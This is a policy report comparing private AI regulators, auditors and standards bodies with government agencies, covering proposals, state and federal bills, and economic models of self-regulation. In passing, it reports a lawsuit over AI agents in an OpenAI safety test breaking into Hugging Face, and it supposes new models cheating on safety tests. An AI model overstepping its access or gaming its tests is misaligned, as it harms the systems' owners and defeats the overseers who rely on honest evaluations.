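# Private Regulators in Place of Government Agencies for AI: Speed, Confidentiality and Accountability

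## What a private regulator is and what is claimed for it

A private regulator is a body outside government, usually funded by the companies it oversees, that sets rules for an industry, checks whether firms follow them, or penalizes those that don't. In the United States such bodies have long overseen stockbrokers and nuclear power plants. Researchers proposed a version for artificial intelligence in 2019, and during 2026 the largest AI companies, several members of Congress and the White House all took up the idea in some form. Supporters expect private bodies to move faster than government agencies, hire better engineers and keep companies' secrets, while critics expect them to serve the companies that fund them.

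Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, has finished a new model and wants to release it next month. The model might be good at breaking into bank software or helping someone make a pathogen, so somebody other than the developer ought to test it first. A government office could do this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with the major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An executive order of June 2026 also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it, as another law firm, Pillsbury, explains.

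The tester could also be a body that industry pays for. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, no frontier model could go on the US market without passing them. For developers, the public and private versions are much alike, including the 30 days. They differ in who pays the testers, who can dismiss them, who can read their findings and who can overrule them. Congress has not chosen between the two. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one of the three main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the other two would rely on private verifiers.

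### Three jobs and four forms

Regulating a company involves writing rules, checking whether the company complies (by testing its model or reading its training records, for example), and enforcing the rules with fines or by blocking a release. Public or private bodies can do each job, and real schemes mix the two. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, public authorities enforce the rules, but private bodies made up mostly of industry participants write the technical standards.

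Much of the dispute over private regulation is about which jobs to hand over. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in August 2026 that private bodies may suit research, standard-setting, testing and auditing, but that any decision that compels disclosure or keeps a model off the market should stay with an agency or wait for its prompt review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* instead divides the jobs by who funds them, arguing that AI companies could pay for the shared testing equipment but should not pay for deciding what "safe" means.

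The members of a self-regulatory organization are the firms it regulates. Some of these organizations answer to nobody outside their industry. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recommends the supervised kind, in which membership is compulsory, the rules have the force of law, and a government agency can direct the organization or veto its actions.

In a regulatory market, several private regulators compete. Government sets the required outcome (an acceptably low accident rate for self-driving cars, for instance), licenses the regulators, and requires each company to buy the services of one. Hadfield and Clark (2026) developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets*; Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would presumably cover. The licensed regulators could write requirements, monitor companies and penalize them, and government would audit whether the regulators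 achieve the required outcome. An independent verification organization (IVO) is similar but has a narrower role. Government licenses or designates it to assess whether an AI system or its developer meets a safety standard. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, doubts that competing private checkers save government much work, because government experts would have to build and run their own tests to know whether the checkers' results are valid.

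An accredited auditor examines a company against rules that somebody else wrote. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe certification as the usual next step, a formal recognition that the company meets the benchmark. The auditor can withhold certification but cannot fine anyone. The company being audited often chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement called client-pays. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

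A voluntary industry body has no legal power over its members. The existing example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, through which most large developers coordinate their risk management. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays press reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. It would be another example if it starts without government oversight.

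Two American bodies come up often in this debate. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which must belong to it to trade. It spends about $1.3 billion a year, which it raises from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect the safety of its own plants. No agency supervises INPO as the SEC supervises FINRA, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the same plants directly.

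### What an agency ordinarily owes the public

Arguments for and against private regulators both start from what a US agency has to do. Before it imposes a new rule on companies, an agency must normally publish a draft, take comments from the public, and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final text. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires this process, which is called notice and comment. People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in federal court, and the court will strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers or failed to give a reasoned explanation. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request the agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets. Congress sets most agencies' budgets each year and can call their heads to hearings.

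None of these duties applies automatically to a private body. A statute can impose some of them, and FINRA's rule changes go out for public comment.

But agencies aren't always bound by every procedural requirement either. Notice and comment applies to binding rules, and much of what the US government now does about frontier AI is nominally voluntary. The June 2026 order states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance, though Mondaq, a legal news service, adds that companies may find it risky to decline. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as still unpublished and, by then, a de facto licensing system. A comparison of private regulators and agencies should therefore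 look at how both operate in practice, not at how statutes describe agencies.

### The case for private bodies

Supporters emphasize speed most. At FINRA, a minor rule change takes effect on publication, after which the public has 60 days to comment and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale rewrite needs comment and approval first, which Thomas says often takes a few months. Hassabis proposes that the AI body renew its tests perhaps every quarter. The testable claim is that a private regulator would respond to a new danger with a binding new rule sooner than a government agency would.

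A quick procedure doesn't establish that. Thomas, who favors self-regulatory organizations, concedes that one left to itself does best to write a single set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. The remedy on offer is a credible threat that the supervising agency will write the next rule if the organization doesn't. There is also a kind of slowness that no choice of institution cures: AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

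Another claimed advantage is pay. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, far beyond the ordinary federal pay scale. The argument needs evidence that private regulators recruit people whom agencies can't get, and that those people find more faults. Higher salaries alone wouldn't show either. Thomas also admits that Congress could in theory give an agency the same advantages, with special pay, industry funding and a faster rulemaking process, but replies that it has never done so for a direct regulator. That may be true of all three together, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, already sets its own pay and runs on fees from the banks. The expertise argument therefore supports flexible pay and stable funding more clearly than it supports private status.

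Supporters also claim that companies will share more with a private regulator because it can keep their information confidential. A private regulator usually lies outside public-records law, so a company can show it a security flaw or a training method without worrying that a rival or a journalist will request the file. If supporters are right, companies should give private regulators material that they withhold from agencies, and the confidentiality benefits the public only if they do. Government can offer confidentiality too. The June order promises developers confidentiality and intellectual-property protections when they share a model with the government. Outside evaluators, meanwhile, have tended to see only what a company lets them see, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, as the Council on Foreign Relations article describes, so being private has not by itself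 secured them wider access.

### The costs

Voters cannot remove a private regulator's board, either directly or through anyone they elect. Hadfield and Clark call the general problem a democratic deficit. How much risk to public health or economic stability to accept for faster innovation is a question of values, and technical skill doesn't qualify anyone to settle it for everyone else. One can assess the problem by asking who can replace the regulator's leaders or rewrite its rules, and whether they have ever done so.

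Thomas counts the same fact as a benefit. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of formerly independent agencies at will, but would not have that power over a private board with a majority of independent members. Whether this is a benefit depends on whether one worries more about a politicized regulator or an unaccountable one, and evidence will only partly help settle that.

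Review of a private regulator's decisions may also be weaker. A brokerage firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court, so a supervised private regulator is still subject to the courts. But people under FINRA investigation lack some protections against self-incrimination that they would have against the government, and a member of the public who thinks a private regulator is too lenient may have nobody to appeal to. The strength of review depends on who can challenge a decision, how long the challenge takes, and how often it succeeds.

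Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. Inspectors may hope for a job at the firm, depend on its engineers to explain what they are inspecting, or know that a harsh report will send next year's contract to a competing evaluator. The last pressure arises under client-pays, and it is why the Council on Foreign Relations article compares company-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An industry-wide levy avoids that pressure, because a brokerage firm that dislikes FINRA's findings can't switch to another regulator. But the industry as a whole still funds the regulator, and an AI body might have only a dozen members, all of them powerful.

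Government agencies suffer capture too, through lobbying and the same movement of staff between regulator and industry, so the question is whether private regulators fare worse. One test is whether inspectors the firm selects and pays report fewer violations than inspectors someone else assigns, when both look at the same thing. Another is whether private regulators punish less than public ones for the same offense.

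The remaining drawback is that the confidentiality that protects a company's secrets also keeps people from learning what the regulator missed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that critics have called self-regulatory organizations opaque and unaccountable, an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but it supports creating one for AI. One could test the criticism by looking at known failures and checking whether the regulator or someone else made them public, and how long that took.

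The usual answer to all four drawbacks is a public backstop, a government agency that can overrule, penalize or replace the private regulator. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said that government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Backstops vary widely in strength. According to Thomas, the SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises, whereas the federal energy regulator can order the electric-grid body to propose a standard but can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate.

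Each approval, appeal and procedure that makes a private regulator more accountable also brings back some of the delay it was supposed to avoid, which is the main point of the Cato Institute essay. In 1975 Congress widened the SEC's authority over self-regulators after finding gaps in their performance, and the SEC has been closely involved ever since. Setting fixed deadlines for agency review and saving the heaviest procedure for decisions that block a model might keep some of the speed. Even so, a scheme should not be credited with both the pace of an unsupervised body and the accountability of a supervised one, so its speed should be judged with the backstop in place.

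### What different kinds of evidence can show

Frontier AI has no established private regulator with binding powers, so most of the evidence comes from elsewhere, and each kind has limits. The text of a bill shows who would hold which powers, but not whether they would use them. The SEC, for example, has broad power to edit its self-regulators' rules but rarely exercises it. Economic theory can show when handing a job to a better-informed private body should be beneficial, but the results depend on assumptions, for instance that government can at least observe the outcome it wants.

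Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. If researchers assign inspectors at random and vary who pays them, a difference in their reports is hard to attribute to anything else. But researchers must be able to check the reports for accuracy afterwards, and there is not yet a settled science of measuring whether a frontier model is safe. Comparisons of public and private regulators doing the same job are more relevant to the choice between them, but the two may inspect different kinds of firms.

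Disclosure law determines what information outsiders can compel, but we can't infer from it what a company would have volunteered under a different law. Court rulings define what government may lawfully delegate, which is a separate question from whether the delegation works. Case histories can show how a regulator failed and in what order things went wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often regulators fail, because inquiries are held after disasters and not after uneventful years.

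Outside assessors have begun working at AI companies. Their work provides the only record that concerns frontier AI itself, but that record is short and comes from companies that agreed to be assessed.

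## The AI proposals and laws as written

Any scheme for private oversight of AI has to settle who licenses the assessors, who chooses each company's assessor, who pays, who reads the findings, and what happens to a company that fails. The proposals and laws differ greatly on these points, and some leave several of them open. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year, and California had set up a system for recognizing AI auditors. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and three of the largest developers were planning their own standards body.

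### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark first proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019, set the idea out again in April 2023, and have revised it since. They start from two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislators and regulators don't know enough about AI to turn what the public wants into rules that work. This is partly because law lags behind invention, but Hadfield and Clark think a faster legislature would still struggle. People value AI systems for solving problems that people can't, which makes their behavior hard to predict or check. General-purpose systems also end up in uses that their designers never tested.

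Governments tend to hand the technical detail to others. Under the EU's AI Act, as first proposed, a company that followed standards written by private bodies would count as complying with the Act, and most providers of high-risk systems could certify their own compliance. Hadfield and Clark object that this creates a democratic deficit by leaving choices about values to industry.

A regulatory market is supposed to fix both deficits by having government set the outcomes and private regulators choose the methods. An outcome can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. To win a license, a private regulator would have to show that its methods achieve the outcome. A licensed regulator of banks might then build its own machine-learning tools and require each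 bank to let it sample transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark argue for private regulators largely because they think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools. They also expect private regulators to work across borders by holding licenses from several governments at once.

It's harder to see how this carries over to frontier AI. A government can count fraudulent transactions every month, but not the pandemics that a regulator averted. A regulator whose clients have caused no catastrophe may be competent or just lucky, so a licensing office would have to judge its methods directly. That is close to the technical judgment that Hadfield and Clark think governments can't make. They concede that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

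Each company would also choose and pay its own regulator. This creates the client-pays conflict of interest, which the government's rules for licensed regulators would have to limit. Hadfield listed OpenAI as an affiliation in 2023, so she, like Clark, had a tie to a company that such a scheme might cover.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, would certify that AI developers meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (being sued for compensation by people who are injured) when customers misuse their models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's chatbot to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the fraudster but generally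 not the developer. Developers could still face claims under civil-rights and consumer-protection law.

Ball proposes overseeing companies rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and several legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed them, even though they were clearly at the frontier. Companies change more slowly, and overseeing them also covers their research practices and the models they use internally. Ball wants government to authorize several private bodies so that different approaches can compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

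Developers would join because they fear lawsuits, and they have some reason to. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But Ball's bargain would probably not cover one prominent case from 2026, a class action against OpenAI over a safety test in which a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code. The case involves no misuse by a customer, and the suit alleges a violation of a computer-fraud statute. A developer worried mainly about its own systems misbehaving would gain little by joining.

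The protection could also defeat claims that injured people would otherwise have won. If courts often hold developers liable for what customers do, developers will join and some victims will lose such claims. Few developers will want the protection if courts seldom do so. The trade is worthwhile only if the higher standard of care prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. A developer that failed its assessment would presumably return to ordinary tort law and still be free to release the model.

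### California

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored California's SB 813. Early drafts of the bill offered developers a liability shield much like Ball's, but it was later removed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis dated July 1, prints the bill with the amendments its author had accepted by then. In that version, an audit under the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so a developer could cite its audit and still lose. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability.

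Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 establishes a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Under the July text, SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

Under SB 813, a public commission writes the standards and private auditors apply them. Auditors use the minimum compliance standard to check whether an AI system meets California law, and the advanced safety standard to check whether it goes well beyond the law and follows emerging best practice. A state agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has shown that it can assess systems against the advanced standard. The commission also develops the procedures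 for suspending auditors, for instance those who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest that impair their independence.

The agency must set up the commission by July 1, 2027. Two of its seven seats go to businesses that develop or deploy AI. The others go to an accountant, an academic who researches AI safety, a civil-society representative, a workers' representative, and the attorney general. The bill originally had the governor appoint five members. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that this would give one branch of government too much influence, and the bill's author gave one appointment each to the Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee.

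The July text of SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor. The commission must publish its standards, but no one has to publish an audit's findings. California legislators had tried several times to go further. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general, but the final law does not include that requirement. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 had called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures for audits or rules of conduct for auditors. The two new laws are meant to build the profession first, on the assumption that the complaint is correct. It isn't obvious that developers will pay for voluntary audits when the main legal benefit is evidence that a court may discount.

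The amendments also affect how quickly the standards must be updated. The Alliance for Secure AI supported SB 813 because technical rules written into a statute can go out of date before they take effect, whereas a standing commission can keep revising its standards. But the July amendments replaced the requirement to review the standards at least once a year with one to review them "regularly", so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing as the number of standards grew.

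The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also noted that the bill didn't say clearly whether the standards had to go through notice and comment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested requiring the commission to adopt them through that process, but the text it printed doesn't include the requirement. The commission will probably be quicker but less accountable to the public if it skips notice and comment. Following the process may make its standards take about as long as any agency's.

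### Illinois and other states

Unlike California, Illinois makes audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

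The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and how well the company's internal controls work. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary on its website.

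The main weakness of the audit is that it mostly checks whether a developer followed its own plan. The act requires each developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a modest framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one. Auditors can recommend better processes for complying, but nothing in the California committee's account of the act indicates that they can demand a stronger framework. The audit should still catch a developer that publishes an impressive safety plan and then ignores it.

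Other states have done less. Connecticut's SB 5 provides for a pilot program, Ohio's HB 628 proposes its own version of IVOs, and Virginia is only studying the idea. TechNet, a trade association, cited Connecticut and Ohio when it opposed SB 813, arguing that developers would face several sets of "best practices" that might be technically incompatible.

### Congress

A federal scheme could solve that problem by licensing verifiers nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis and have it license IVOs. Every large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted documents, records and staff.

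The draft gives the verifiers a broader job than the Illinois auditors have. An IVO would check whether the developer complies with the act and whether the developer's safety framework and risk monitoring are adequate, so it could criticize a weak plan that the developer had followed fully. The Center would review the results and could refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement. The Center could also suspend or revoke an IVO's license. The public would see less than in Illinois because the Center's reports would only summarize findings in aggregate, so a reader might learn that some developers had fallen short without learning which.

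Trahan's FRONTIER Act dates from July 2026, and she has since revised it. According to a December account by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, the revised bill would rely on private verifiers under a new Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. A verifier that found a problem could therefore report it to an agency able to stop the release. The bill would not override stronger state laws, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it harder to say what verifiers would require of developers.

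Anthropic has published its own design, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed them.

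Anthropic's accompanying framework is unusually specific about publication. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including whether the evaluator disagrees with the report's main claims and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. The developer could put few limits on what the evaluator published, apart from protecting confidential information. The framework also suggests funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund, so that they don't depend on any one developer. Although a frontier developer wrote the framework, it leaves developers less control over the findings than the Illinois law does.

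None of these federal plans is close to becoming law. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with President Trump still opposed to federal legislation.

### A standards body with and without the government

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a single body modeled on FINRA, so developers could not choose an easier examiner. He wrote that the funding would have to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", to pay for technical talent and the computing power for large-scale tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A plan developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would have had the body report to the SEC, as FINRA does. In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations article said that industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator of this kind.

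By September the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to press reports relayed by Stan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the press reports, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang of Nvidia. These accounts are broadly consistent but rest largely on unnamed sources. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got any further involved.

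The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on September 24 that the three companies were planning a body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), had apparently not launched by early December.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. Certifying auditors would give it some influence even without legal powers, if customers or legislators came to expect companies to use a certified auditor. Nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have over a company that ignored it.

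The working group was also still debating whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI, the government's testing center, already does some of this work, but some members think it lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more of their own. Membership was also undecided, though 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the first round. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and these developers could come under its standards later if their models reached the threshold.

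This is an awkward power for three competitors to hold. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, which clearly raises an antitrust issue. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organization would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create one mainly to respond to public worry.

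The choice of leaders could reassure some of these critics. Names under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Barnes would bring rare expertise, but SAFA might certify organizations like METR. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

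### The White House accord

Days after the report on SAFA, the White House reached an agreement with a wider group of companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which provides for internal controls, outside audits, and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Zuckerberg called it "a start".

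Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the federal standards body, accepted outside audits under the accord. But each company hires its own auditor, and no common body examines them all.

In December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Each company will also "aim", in Stan's wording, to have its board committee meet by that date. The companies will probably choose their auditors before SAFA exists to certify them, and possibly before California's commission has written any standards.

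### The schemes compared

The table covers the schemes whose terms are specific enough to compare, with SB 813 in its July 2026 text.

| Scheme and status | Who licenses the assessor | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sees the findings | After a failed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark), proposal | Government, by testing its methods against required outcomes | Company, among licensed regulators | Company | Private regulator; government checks whether outcomes are met | Private regulator can impose penalties |
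| Opt-in certification (Ball), proposal | Government authorizes several bodies | Developer, which may also stay out | Presumably the developer | Private body, under government oversight | Presumably no protection from tort suits over customer misuse |
| Hassabis's standards body, proposal | Single body; the SEC would supervise it under the Bessent plan | No choice of body | Mostly industry | The body; publication unclear | Nothing binding at first; later, no US release |
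| Anthropic's framework, proposal | Possible licensing system | Developer, among qualified evaluators | Government or pooled funding suggested | Public, through the evaluator's review | Government blocks or reverses release |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California law | State agency designates IVOs; state registry lists auditors | Company, if it wants an audit | Presumably the company | No duty to publish in SB 813 | No liability for that alone; audit is relevant evidence in court |
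| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois law | No license described; accepted auditing standards apply | Developer | Developer | Two state offices; public gets a summary | Report lists deviations; attorney general can see it |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Federal Center licenses IVOs | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Center; public gets aggregate reports | Center can refer the matter to the attorney general |
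| White House accord, voluntary | Nobody | Company | Presumably the company | Board committee reviews compliance; no publication duty announced | No enforcement mechanism |
| SAFA, planned | SAFA would certify auditors | Undecided | Presumably its members | Undecided | Powers not set out |

In nearly every scheme with several assessors, the company picks its own assessor. Anthropic's framework would at least separate that choice from the payment by paying assessors from a pooled fund. Hassabis's proposal for a single body would remove the choice, though the industry as a whole would still fund the body.

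### Which schemes replace an agency

Only SAFA and the White House accord would involve no public regulator, and neither needs a law. No federal agency has clear power to license frontier models, so they would take the place of an agency that Congress hasn't created, rather than an existing one. A later order or statute could still put SAFA under an agency, since the White House asked for industry agreement before the government took any further part. SAFA's existence could also become a reason to leave the government out.

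The other schemes keep a public authority, but its role varies widely. A regulatory market would delegate the most to private firms, which would write the detailed rules, check compliance and impose penalties. Ball's private bodies would also develop their own standards, for developers that chose to join. Hassabis's body would design the tests and eventually decide which models could be sold. It belongs in this group if the SEC supervises it.

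The Great American AI Act draft and the Illinois law delegate much less. Private assessors would inspect the developers and report, but public officials would still enforce the law. Poor assessments might lead officials to act too late or not at all, but the assessors could not set lax legal rules or waive an offender's fine. Under Anthropic's plan, too, the evaluator would report and the government would decide whether to stop a release.

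California is harder to classify. A public commission writes the standards and a state agency can withdraw an IVO's designation, so the auditors clearly work under public authority. But under the July text, neither the commission nor the auditors can require a developer to submit to an assessment or take action against one that fails, so the state would regulate the auditors much more than the AI companies.

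## Economic theory of delegated regulation

A government that delegates regulation to a private body gains expertise but risks capture. An AI evaluator might know which tests a new model is likely to cheat on and still prefer to avoid conflict with the model's developer, especially if the developer could switch to a more lenient evaluator.

Economic models can't measure these effects for AI, but they show what a scheme needs to work. Two models are close to current proposals. One has a single industry body, much like Hassabis's standards body, with government able to step in. The other has private regulators in a regulatory market.

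### A self-regulator under threat

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a model designed for financial markets. A client hires an agent to make an investment but can't see whether it turns out well or badly. An agent whose investment did well can therefore report that it did badly and keep the difference.

Clients can get agents to report results honestly by promising them a share of any good result. That share can be smaller if somebody investigates reports of bad results and fines agents who lie. A self-regulatory organization decides how often to investigate, and it wants to maximize the profits of its members, the agents. It therefore investigates rarely, which forces clients to offer a larger share. The agents compete with one another for clients, but their control of enforcement gives them market power as a group. That power is limited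 because clients with good alternatives will take their money elsewhere if the agents' share gets too large.

In the model, a government that cares about the clients can also investigate, but its investigations cost more because it has less access to information. It sees how often the self-regulator investigates and then decides whether to add investigations of its own.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) assign numerical values to the model in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*. In their main version, an investigation costs the self-regulator 10 units and the government 40, and each can choose among three investigation rates. The government's payoff represents the clients' gains.

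| Self-regulator's investigation rate | Its payoff with no government | Government's best reply | Self-regulator's payoff after the reply | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | Investigate another 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | Do nothing | 11 | 13 |

If the government cannot investigate, the self-regulator investigates 32% of bad reports and earns 17. If the government can, the same 32% rate prompts it to use its own, expensive investigators, and the self-regulator earns only 10. The self-regulator therefore does best by investigating 67%, the rate the government would have chosen by itself, because the government then does not investigate. The threat of government investigation thus roughly doubles enforcement.

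Van Koten and Ortmann also tested this on 168 people in Prague, who played the two roles in pairs for ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with 11% expected from random choices. The people playing the self-regulator, who had to anticipate the government's reply, made most of the mistakes. The results are decent support for the logic, but they don't show whether a real government would respond well, because the government players were paid to do so.

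The model assumes that the government can see how strict the self-regulator is and will act if it is too lax. These assumptions may not hold for AI, because nobody has decided who would see SAFA's findings and Congress is at an impasse over AI. Even in the good outcome, the government does nothing, so an agency might look idle. If a legislature then cut the agency's budget, it would remove the threat of government action.

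The threat also weakens as public investigations get more expensive. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the government's cost from 40 to 55, the rate the self-regulator had to match fell from 67% to 54%. So building technical capacity inside government should make a private regulator stricter, even if the government rarely uses it.

It's plausible that, as the model assumes, an industry body could examine AI systems more cheaply than an agency and would favor its members. Other assumptions fit AI less well. In the model, agents cheat their own clients, who can leave, but someone who catches an engineered virus may never have used the AI system that helped to make it. An AI self-regulator with no government behind it could therefore be laxer than the one in the model. The model also assumes that investigations reveal the truth, whereas a safety test may miss a dangerous ability.

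Clients can also punish agents by avoiding those with bad reputations. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that a self-regulator's investigations can crowd out this punishment and leave clients worse off. An AI safety certificate might have a similar effect if customers stopped scrutinizing developers that had one.

### Paying competing regulators

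*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. In the model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. Companies that skip safety work move faster and usually win, but they risk a disaster that destroys their gains. The paper is mostly about a "dilemma zone", in which society would be better off if companies did the safety work but competition pushes them to skip it.

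Private regulators move first. A regulator can invest in good tools and staff, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, or it can save the money and catch nobody. Companies see its choice and then decide how careful to be. A company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. In much of the dilemma zone, this is enough to make companies act safely under a regulator that has invested, but they still act recklessly under one that hasn't.

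A good regulator earns 1 unit less profit than a bad one, so regulators won't be good without public money. The government can't tell which regulators are good, and a flat subsidy would reward good and bad ones equally. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two conditional payments, each worth 1.2 units.

A bounty pays the regulator for catching an unsafe company, so the public pays only for results. But companies act safely when they face a good regulator, so a good regulator catches nobody and loses 1 unit, while a bad one breaks even. Regulators therefore learn to stop investing, and companies go back to acting as they would have with no scheme.

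A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator in advance and takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. A good regulator receives 1.2 units and spends 1, leaving it with 0.2, while a bad one forfeits the payment and earns nothing. Investing is now worthwhile, as it would be with any payment above 1 unit.

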